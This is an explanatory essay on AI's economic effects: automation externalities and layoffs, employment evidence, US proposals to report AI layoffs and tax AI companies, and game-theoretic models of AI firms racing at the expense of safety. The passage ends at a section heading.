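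Voluntary agreements fail because each member gains by breaking them. If four of five firms kept their promise to automate 42%, the fifth would still choose 63% and benefit from the others' restraint. Firms would also find it hard to check how much work a rival had given to AI. Firms that deal with each other for years can sometimes punish cheating, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here, since automation is hard to reverse.

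An automation tax charges a firm for the damage its automation does to other firms. Each of the five firms already bears 0.07 of the 0.35 in lost spending, so a tax of 0.28 makes it bear the full amount and leads it to automate 35% of its tasks. To set the bill, the government must know how many tasks a firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, and they warn that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad.

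The tax is less attractive to firms than the result suggests. At 35% automation, it collects 0.098 for every task in the firm, more than the 0.061 the firm earns from automation. Firms therefore gain from the tax only if the government refunds it to them. If the money goes to displaced workers instead, firms are worse off than they would be without the tax, so they would have good reason to oppose it.

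### How much depends on the assumptions

The 35% benchmark is the rate a cartel of the five firms would choose. In the basic model, each firm makes the same amount of goods however much it automates, so when spending falls, the price falls until everything sells. Suppose that outside customers spend 1 for every task in the industry. Moving from 35% to 63% automation then cuts the price by about 7%, so those customers get more for their money. Part of what the firms lose is therefore a gain to their customers, which the paper's measure of welfare leaves out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in a version of the model where AI raises output as well as cutting costs. Each firm then automates still more to win sales from its rivals, and the gap between the firms' rate and the cartel's widens.

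The industry's workers lose far more than they gain from the lower price. Their total income falls to about 76% of its original level at the automation rate a cartel would choose, and to 56% at the competitive rate. A government that cared about these workers would therefore want less automation than the rate that is best for the firms. The case for intervening is stronger for the workers' sake than for the firms' owners.

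The model covers one industry whose workers spend half their income on its product (λ = 0.5), which is true of few industries. Block's former employees presumably spend very little on payment services, and if λ were 0.02, the gap with five firms would be about one percentage point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that modeling a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers spend less on every industry's products. That is a fair reply, but it depends on effects across the whole economy, where it is hard to assume that owners spend none of their profits. If they spent half on the firms' products, the competitive rate would fall from 63% to 58%. Money paid for AI also becomes income for chip makers, builders and electricians, some of whom will spend it.

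The assumption about re-employment matters even more. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Pennsylvania were still earning about 25% less several years later. This is serious harm, but it implies that they eventually recovered about 75% of their pay, while the example assumes 30%. Using 75% reduces the gap from 28 points to 10. The 30% figure better suits the first months after a layoff, or a future in which AI also takes over the new jobs.

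The model builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who stress two ways labour markets have adjusted in the past. New technology creates tasks that people can do, and falling wages make replacing workers less worthwhile. New tasks would raise η. A drop in wages from 1 to 0.8 in the example would cut the competitive rate to 44% and the gap to 22 points, but it would also make the workers who kept their jobs poorer.

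Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, made a broader objection in February 2026. He was responding to a widely discussed Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs set off a spiral of falling demand. Flight argued that higher productivity lowers costs and lets people afford more, and that a spiral would require AI to replace almost all labour while governments did nothing. Central banks can also cut interest rates when spending weakens. The model does not include a central bank, and a good one could offset much of the fall in total demand, though it could not restore an individual worker's lost career.

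Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that firms automate too much even without a shortage of customers. They study displaced workers who can't borrow enough to get through a long search for work. Firms ignore this hardship when they automate, so even a monopolist would automate too much. This may be a more robust reason to slow automation, since it depends only on workers having little savings and taking a long time to find another job.

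### Effects on employment so far

The layoff trap arises only if many people lose income at about the same time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and that AI was a main reason in over half the cases. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs, counted 1.2 million across all American industries that year, of which employers linked about 55,000, or less than 5%, to AI. Block's case shows how unreliable employers' explanations for layoffs are, and other employers may have reasons not to mention AI, so studies of actual employment are better evidence.

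The best-known sign of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records covering millions of American workers from ADP, a large payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The number of young software developers fell nearly 20% from its 2022 peak. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and much less in those where they use it for help.

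The period the researchers studied began as interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending pandemic hiring sprees like Block's. Accounting for how well each firm was doing doesn't fully separate these effects from AI's, because a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

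*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on users' earnings or hours in Denmark, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use, then linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The data run only to 2024, when most people used AI to draft and look things up and few had agents that could finish a task.

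In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale measured how quickly people across the whole American workforce were shifting between occupations. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of jobs changed only slightly faster than it did in the early years of the internet, and part of that shift began before the release. These results can all be true because workers under 26 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so they could suffer badly while the overall figures barely moved.

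Evidence from early 2026 points the same way. Flight noted in his February reply to Citrini that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before. In March, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared unemployment in the occupations where people actually use AI most with unemployment in those where they hardly use it. They found no systematic increase in unemployment in the exposed group since late 2022. But workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in what such studies find, but the employment figures came from a government survey. All this evidence predates the much more capable agents of late 2026.

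Employers can stop hiring beginners without announcing layoffs or paying severance, so counts of job cuts miss much of the damage to young people. The model describes established workers on full salaries losing their jobs, which would reduce total spending more than a halt in hiring beginners.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for their effect to show. They suggest watching for profits that fall during mass layoffs, especially in customer support and software. Block's rising profits don't contradict their argument, since a firm that automates before its rivals should gain. Falling profits wouldn't confirm it either, because ordinary competition also forces firms to pass their savings on to customers. A better test would be whether customers' total spending falls after many firms have cut staff, and whether it falls most where the displaced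 workers used to shop.

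## Proposals to make AI's gains pay for lost jobs

To charge firms for each task they automate, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend, a government must first find out which jobs have been automated. American lawmakers have made the most progress on this step. Three states now have laws or rules that require employers to say whether AI is a reason for a mass layoff. At the federal level, plans to tax AI or share its profits exist only as bills, a white paper and executives' suggestions. Most of these plans would help people after they lose their jobs but would barely affect an employer's decision to replace them.

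### Reporting layoffs

Federal and state Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) acts require large American employers to give advance warning of mass layoffs. New York's act covers private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and applies, for example, when a closure puts 25 people out of work, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). In March 2025, the state began requiring employers to tick a box on its WARN form if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then to name the technology.

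In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI, as HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) pointed out. Employers have been more willing to cite AI outside these filings. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The share was almost 5% in 2025. If one in twenty of New York's filers had cut jobs because of AI, about eight should have ticked the box.

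So the true number probably isn't zero. An employer that ticks the box risks bad publicity and gains nothing, and when its motives are mixed, as Block's were, nobody can easily prove that it should have ticked the box. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until the state says clearly what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

California's version, SB 951, requires more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Its main trigger is a layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. If AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must report the number of jobs affected, the occupations, the functions the technology will take over and the type of technology. The state will publish quarterly totals. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date, but the final text on GovBuddy's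 *SB 951* (2026) gives no date, and most California laws without one take effect the following January. A similar requirement took effect in Connecticut in October 2026.

Earlier drafts of SB 951, recorded in the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), went well beyond reporting. One would have required 90 days' notice when automation displaced as few as 25 workers, given displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other jobs there, and made employers who gave no notice liable for back pay. These rules would have made replacing people slower and more expensive, but legislators removed them all. They also removed a requirement that companies tell the state when they permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI, and instead ordered a study of the subject by January 2028.

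That last cut leaves a large gap, because the clearest signs of harm so far are in the hiring of young workers. Thomson Reuters (2026) noted while the bill was pending that gradual workforce changes may never trigger a layoff notice, even if they add up to many lost jobs. A company that leaves support jobs empty as people quit, as Salesforce said it had done, has nothing to report.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would close much of this gap. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter to the Department of Labor on layoffs due to AI, positions left unfilled, new hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. The department would publish the results. The Senate sent the bill to committee,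 and three House members introduced a version in June 2026, but Congress has not passed either. That month, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

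Better figures would help governments decide whether to act and whom to help, but they would put little pressure on employers beyond some embarrassment. If a later law based a tax on these reports, employers would have even more reason to leave the box empty.

### Taxing AI companies

Lawmakers and executives have therefore based their proposals on things that are easier to count than lost jobs, such as tokens, sales and electricity. The table draws on two surveys of these proposals, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy).

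| Proposed by | Charge | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar (bill, August 2026) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI sales, whichever is larger | Public jobs and training |
| Sen. Ron Wyden (white paper, August 2026) | A low percentage of data centres' gross revenue, plus an end to some tax breaks | Undecided, with priority for people AI harms |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas (bill, August 2026) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by large data centres | Housing, public lands, clean-up and infrastructure |
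| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (suggestion) | 3% of revenue from model use | "redistributed in some way" |

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the most developed of these proposals. Its tax rates would rise when unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passed 5%. The revenue would pay for full-time jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. By the end of August, the bill had four sponsors, all Democrats, and had not received a vote.

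Casar also wants to influence employers. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues that the tax would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate a job. The argument has some merit, because American employers pay payroll tax of 7.65% on top of most wages and nothing comparable on AI, a difference that OnLabor also stresses. But the proposed charge is too small to offset that difference. In the customer-service example, an employee's answer costs $6, of which payroll tax might be 30 cents. A 3% charge on Fin's 99-cent fee, passed on in full, would add 3 cents. If the charge applied only to the $9,000 a month that the underlying model's developer earns from the firm's conversations, it would come to $270 a month, or less than half a cent for each resolved query.

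In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative five-firm example, the automation tax is 28% of the wage, or as much as $1.68 on a $6 query. Even a tenth of that would exceed Casar's charge, which would raise money from automation without slowing it much.

### What a 3% charge would raise, and who would pay it

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that revenue were taxable, a 3% tax would raise $509 million a quarter, or about $2 billion a year. If a public job costs $80,000 a year, including health insurance and other benefits, Anthropic's tax would pay for about 25,000 jobs. OpenAI's tax, on revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, would pay for another 15,000. The total of about 40,000 jobs is under a third of the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

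The tax would quickly raise more money if AI sales kept rising by almost half each quarter. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, and will be needed if it is right. This is a good reason to link the tax to AI revenue, although sales could also grow rapidly because AI helps people do their jobs.

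Anthropic's customers might end up paying the tax. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and a tax on its sales would have nearly doubled that loss. It would surely try to raise its prices, and since its large American rivals would owe the same tax, it could probably pass on most of the cost. Customers would then pay $3.09 for tokens that now cost $3. They could avoid the increase by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Casar's bill taxes companies that run such models only if they use them to reduce workforce costs, so the tax would again depend on employers admitting that they had replaced people.

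Workers might bear some of the cost too. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on computing would lead investors to build less or build elsewhere, making workers less productive and lowering their wages. His argument applies better to a tax on data centres, which companies can build in another country, than to a tax on sales to American customers that also covers foreign sellers.

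### Objections to taxing AI

Tokens are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure job losses. Casar's charge would apply at the same rate to an agent that replaces support workers and to an assistant that helps a new employee learn. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour taxing AI services that people consume directly and, for now, sparing AI that businesses use to produce other things, because a tax on a productive tool makes everything produced with it more expensive. That argument is standard in public finance, but the exemption would cover the uses that displace workers. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council. *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses this and states that the company had no input.

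The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to slowing AI at all. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), ITIF argues, like Frank Flight, that automation lets people afford more, and it expects the extra demand to create jobs. It would rather improve training and unemployment insurance. According to Leddy, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, writing for Brookings, expect an AI tax to slow adoption and raise less than its supporters hope. They would instead reform taxes on capital generally. A charge as small as Casar's would probably slow adoption very little.

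Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, objects that Wyden's charge on data centres could take more than a business's entire profit, because it applies to revenue. At a rate of 3%, a data centre with revenue of $100 million and a profit of $2 million would owe $3 million. The Tax Foundation warns that Wyden's plan, like a bill from Warner, could also drive data-centre investment overseas.

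Both would stop data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year. The Tax Foundation defends such deductions as neutral, and firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy replies that the rules should treat automation and labour roughly equally, and currently don't. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes blocking data centres but would also remove their subsidies, and he predicts that companies will build them anyway. If he is right, ending the subsidies would save public money but protect few jobs.

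### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders published his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock instead of cash, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of their value to Americans each year, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

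Half of OpenAI would be worth $625 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation from its latest funding round. A 5% annual payout would be about $31 billion, or roughly $92 for each American. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise that money. Like a universal basic income, the payment would not change how much an employer saves by automating.

Sanders also wants the public to have seats on the companies' boards. He said these directors could work to stop decisions that lead to widespread job losses, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. They could perhaps keep OpenAI from selling a particular agent, but customers decide whom to lay off, and they could buy a similar agent from a smaller or foreign company.

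### Wage insurance, benefits and retraining

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job, so it works best when other jobs are available. The United States ran a small version for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade, until Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who moved from a $43,000 support job to one paying $33,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those who could claim the insurance returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

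Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. But AI could ruin job prospects in one occupation, or for most beginners, long before the national rate reached 8.5%, and unemployment benefits generally go to people who have already held a job.

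Retraining is much more popular with politicians than taxes are, and 85% of working-class voters supported large-scale programmes in a June poll reported by Common Dreams. The evidence for retraining is weaker. In a large randomised trial of federal job programmes, reported by the research firm Mathematica in 2017, personal help from career advisers raised earnings, but access to money for training added little over 30 months. One House bill would instead give employers a tax credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per worker each year. The credit could make keeping an employee slightly cheaper than replacing one, but an employer could claim it and still cut jobs later.

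### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose, and what they ask for

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page set of ideas. The paper raised the possibility of higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, a tax tied to automation, and safety nets that expand automatically in a crisis. It also called for a public wealth fund that AI companies would help seed and that would pay dividends to Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point, and the company has invited applications for grants to develop the ideas.

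OpenAI's earlier requests to the government were more concrete. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) asked for investment in manufacturing, looser energy regulation and federal money for training workers. It also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. That would make computing cheaper relative to labour, the opposite effect of an automation tax.

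Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) matched policies to how severe the disruption might become. It listed training grants and tax incentives for keeping workers for milder disruption, then taxes on computing or tokens and finally national wealth funds with stakes in AI as it worsened. The company offered these as ideas for discussion. It has also funded economic research with grants of up to $50,000. In *Build AI in America* (July 2025), it asked the government for faster permits for data centres and power lines.

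Amodei has gone further than his company. He said the 3% charge was against his own economic interest but a "reasonable solution to the problem". In June 2026 he called for taxes on AI companies or capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). He also called for incentives to retain employees, one of the few ideas from either company that would directly change the decision to replace a worker. They would be expensive, because most of the money would go to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. Paying $2,000 a year for each of America's 2.8 million customer service representatives would cost $5.6 billion, nearly three times what the 3% charge would raise from Anthropic.

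Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 whether they supported the tax and public-ownership bills before Congress, and neither answered. By then, Altman had met Sanders and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Endorsing a tax in general commits an executive to little, so backing a specific bill would be better evidence that the company is willing to pay.

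### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Wyden, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is in line to chair it and could then hold hearings on his own tax and benefit plans.

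The elections have not yet changed any law on AI and jobs. Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse in January, so Casar, Warner and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, whose administration has promoted AI as essential to American competitiveness, can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Reporting and retraining bills have a better chance than taxes on AI companies because both already have Republican sponsors. The taxes are supported almost entirely by Democrats and Sanders, an independent who votes with them.

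## Why a company that fears the danger may race anyway

Some of the executives who have suggested taxing their own industry also say AI could end in catastrophe. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Sam Altman said models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all kept building more capable models since signing a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

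AI company leaders who warn of the danger may race anyway because they don't mean what they say, or because each thinks their own company would handle the technology more safely than its rivals. Economists have an explanation that assumes neither. The reward for being first is so large that each company spends less on safety than all of them would prefer, and a company that slows down alone may lose that reward and still face the danger.

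### Speed, safety and a shared disaster

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. In their model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, precautions slow each company down, the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Doom harms every firm, no matter which one causes it.

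The following example is an illustration of these assumptions, with invented numbers and formulas simple enough to check by hand. It leaves out the cost of waiting. Companies A and B have equal budgets. A spends a share a of its budget on speed and the rest on safety, and B spends a share b on speed. A's chance of winning is a/(a + b). The chance of disaster is half the winner's speed share, so a winner that spent 40% on speed brings a 20% risk. Without a disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each company 100. A's expected gain is therefore:

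100 × a/(a + b) × (1 − a/2) − 100 × (chance of disaster)

Suppose both companies spend 20% on speed. Each has an even chance of winning, the risk of disaster is 10%, and each expects to gain 45 − 10 = 35. But if B raises its share to 31%, its expected gain rises to 38 and A's falls to 22. A has the same incentive, and only when both spend 40% on speed does neither gain by changing its share alone. By then the risk of disaster has doubled to 20%, and each company expects to gain just 20. This happens even though both companies can foresee it and fear the disaster as much as they want the prize.

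### More companies, and a race that everyone expects to lose

Adding companies to the example makes it worse:

| Companies | Budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 57% | 29% | −14 |

A company's caution prevents a disaster only if that company wins the race, and the more rivals it has, the less likely it is to win. Moving faster raises its chance of winning by lowering every rival's. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms spend less on safety and more on speed.

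With four companies, each expects to lose 9 by racing. If one withdrew, the other three would keep racing with a 25% chance of disaster, and the one that withdrew would expect to lose 25, so it stays in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms may as well take part "and hope to be the one that wins", since a catastrophe would hit them anyway.

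Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that if a company would lose as much in a disaster whether it deployed first or waited, even an enormous potential loss would not deter it from racing. This holds only if the company has no influence over the risk. In the two-company example, each company can reduce the risk by winning with more care than its rival would have taken. If each company's loss from a disaster were 300 instead of 100, both would cut their speed spending from 40% to 22%. Fear does restrain a company that believes its own precautions work, but the company still holds back less than the companies would if they decided together.

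The effect of adding competitors is also less certain than the table suggests. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) modelled a dangerous contest in which additional players made everyone less reckless. The later model fits AI companies better in one respect, since they have to divide scarce computing between speed and safety. According to the Harris School's account, however, when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can improve safety because it can then pursue both. It therefore doesn't follow that governments should simply ration computing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, a policy that the largest companies would presumably also welcome for reasons other than safety.

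### What a promise to slow down can achieve

Suppose A makes a binding promise to spend only 20% on speed. B then needs less speed to win, and its precautions matter more because it is now more likely than A to win. B therefore reduces the share it spends on speed from 40% to 31%.

| | A's speed share | B's speed share | Chance of disaster | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
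| Only A makes a promise | 20% | 31% | 13% | 22 | 38 |
| A rule binds both | 20% | 20% | 10% | 35 | 35 |

A comes out slightly ahead, although B gains far more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to a slower, safer course. But if A cut its speed share to 10%, its expected gain would drop to 18, less than it gets from racing, even though B would slow further, to 24%. And once B had slowed to 31%, A could raise its gain from 22 to 27 by secretly returning to 36%, so B would need some way to check A's speed.

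Other models suggest that it matters a great deal whether firms can check on their rivals. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms decide when to stop development for good, and the danger ends once all have stopped. If each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each holds out for the other to stop first, and they push the technology further, which raises the risk of ruin. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a strategy called pacing, in which two firms race while their models are within safe limits, then advance only as fast as safety improves. A firm that falls behind may race to catch up. This cooperation can last if the firms keep responding to each other, which a model with a single decision cannot capture.

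*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about nations, disputes the claim that racing is the best choice no matter what an opponent does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that the prize may be smaller than it looks.

The table also shows why a worried company might ask for regulation. Company A expects to gain 35 under a rule that binds both companies, compared with 22 if it slows down alone. Company B would rather A slowed down alone, but it prefers the rule to an open race. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may back regulation for reasons other than public spirit, since common limits relieve the pressure to cut safety. A company might also want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether the rule would slow the company's own next model.

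### Discounting, shared danger and the contest for first place

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate incentives to hurry. Three companies are passing through a takeoff period, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves it. Each company decides what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to prepare for each new level of capability. A company's payoff is:

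(chance that nobody causes a catastrophe) × (discount for arriving later) × (Πp + B)

Here Π is the value of the commercial prize, p is the company's chance of winning it, and B is what each company is worth without it. Arriving early raises p but doesn't guarantee victory. A company one year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one third.

Gan then asks how much safer one more month would have to make the industry before a company would accept the delay. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to the company because money now is worth more than money later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning improve. That makes 2.75%. But its own research creates only a third of the industry's danger, so it demands three times as much safety in return, or 8.25%. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a sensitivity κ (kappa) of the prize to arrival dates,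 and a share π of the industry's value that depends on the prize, the threshold is:

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π = 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5%

Discounting accounts for the 0.25%, harm to the other companies for the 0.50%, and the contest for first place for the 7.5%. These percentages refer to hazard, a rate of danger added up over time. At the starting point of Gan's scenario, a reduction of 8.25% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If a rule delayed all three companies together, a month's delay would be justified by about one thirty-third of that improvement, because no company's odds of winning would change.

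The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each incentive. The duration in the third row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
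| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest before making companies count all the danger they create closes about 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it afterwards closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, so Gan averages the two results and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest. That share would be 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race were 25% instead of 75%.

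None of these figures was measured at real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research and chose κ to match. So the 7.5% is what the contest would have to be worth to explain such a fast race. The spending assumption is plausible, since most of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and future models. But a common rule that cut this research to 0.06% would practically halt it, so the version with a 12-month limit is a more realistic guide. The "others" harmed in the formula are only the rival companies. The formula leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better models.

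Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about promises by a single company. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize, Π, is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company has without it, B, where N is the number of companies. This is always true with two companies, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its pledge to pause, has more than one serious rival, so the model doesn't guarantee that its rivals would slow in response. A common rule changes this calculation only if it limits speed. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race.

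An alternative to a common rule is for all the companies to publish every advance in capability as soon as they make it. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the pace the rule would have set, without anyone ordering them to. In practice, though, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors would read what they published too.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the same game to AI models,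 reports an expected length of nine rounds and a prize of 100, split if the players tied.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people choose more safely, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

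After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so trailing players took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead did not reduce the odds and may have raised them slightly. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

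The experiment is weak evidence of how companies behave. The participants had no boards, investors or safety teams, and they made decisions in minutes that a company might debate for months. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test the shared disaster at the centre of the race models. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so it can't show how people would have chosen without a rival. It does support the narrower idea that people match a competitor's risk-taking even when their own potential losses stay the same. If executives do the same, companies could copy a rival's restraint as well as its visible shortcuts.

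### When competition pays for safety

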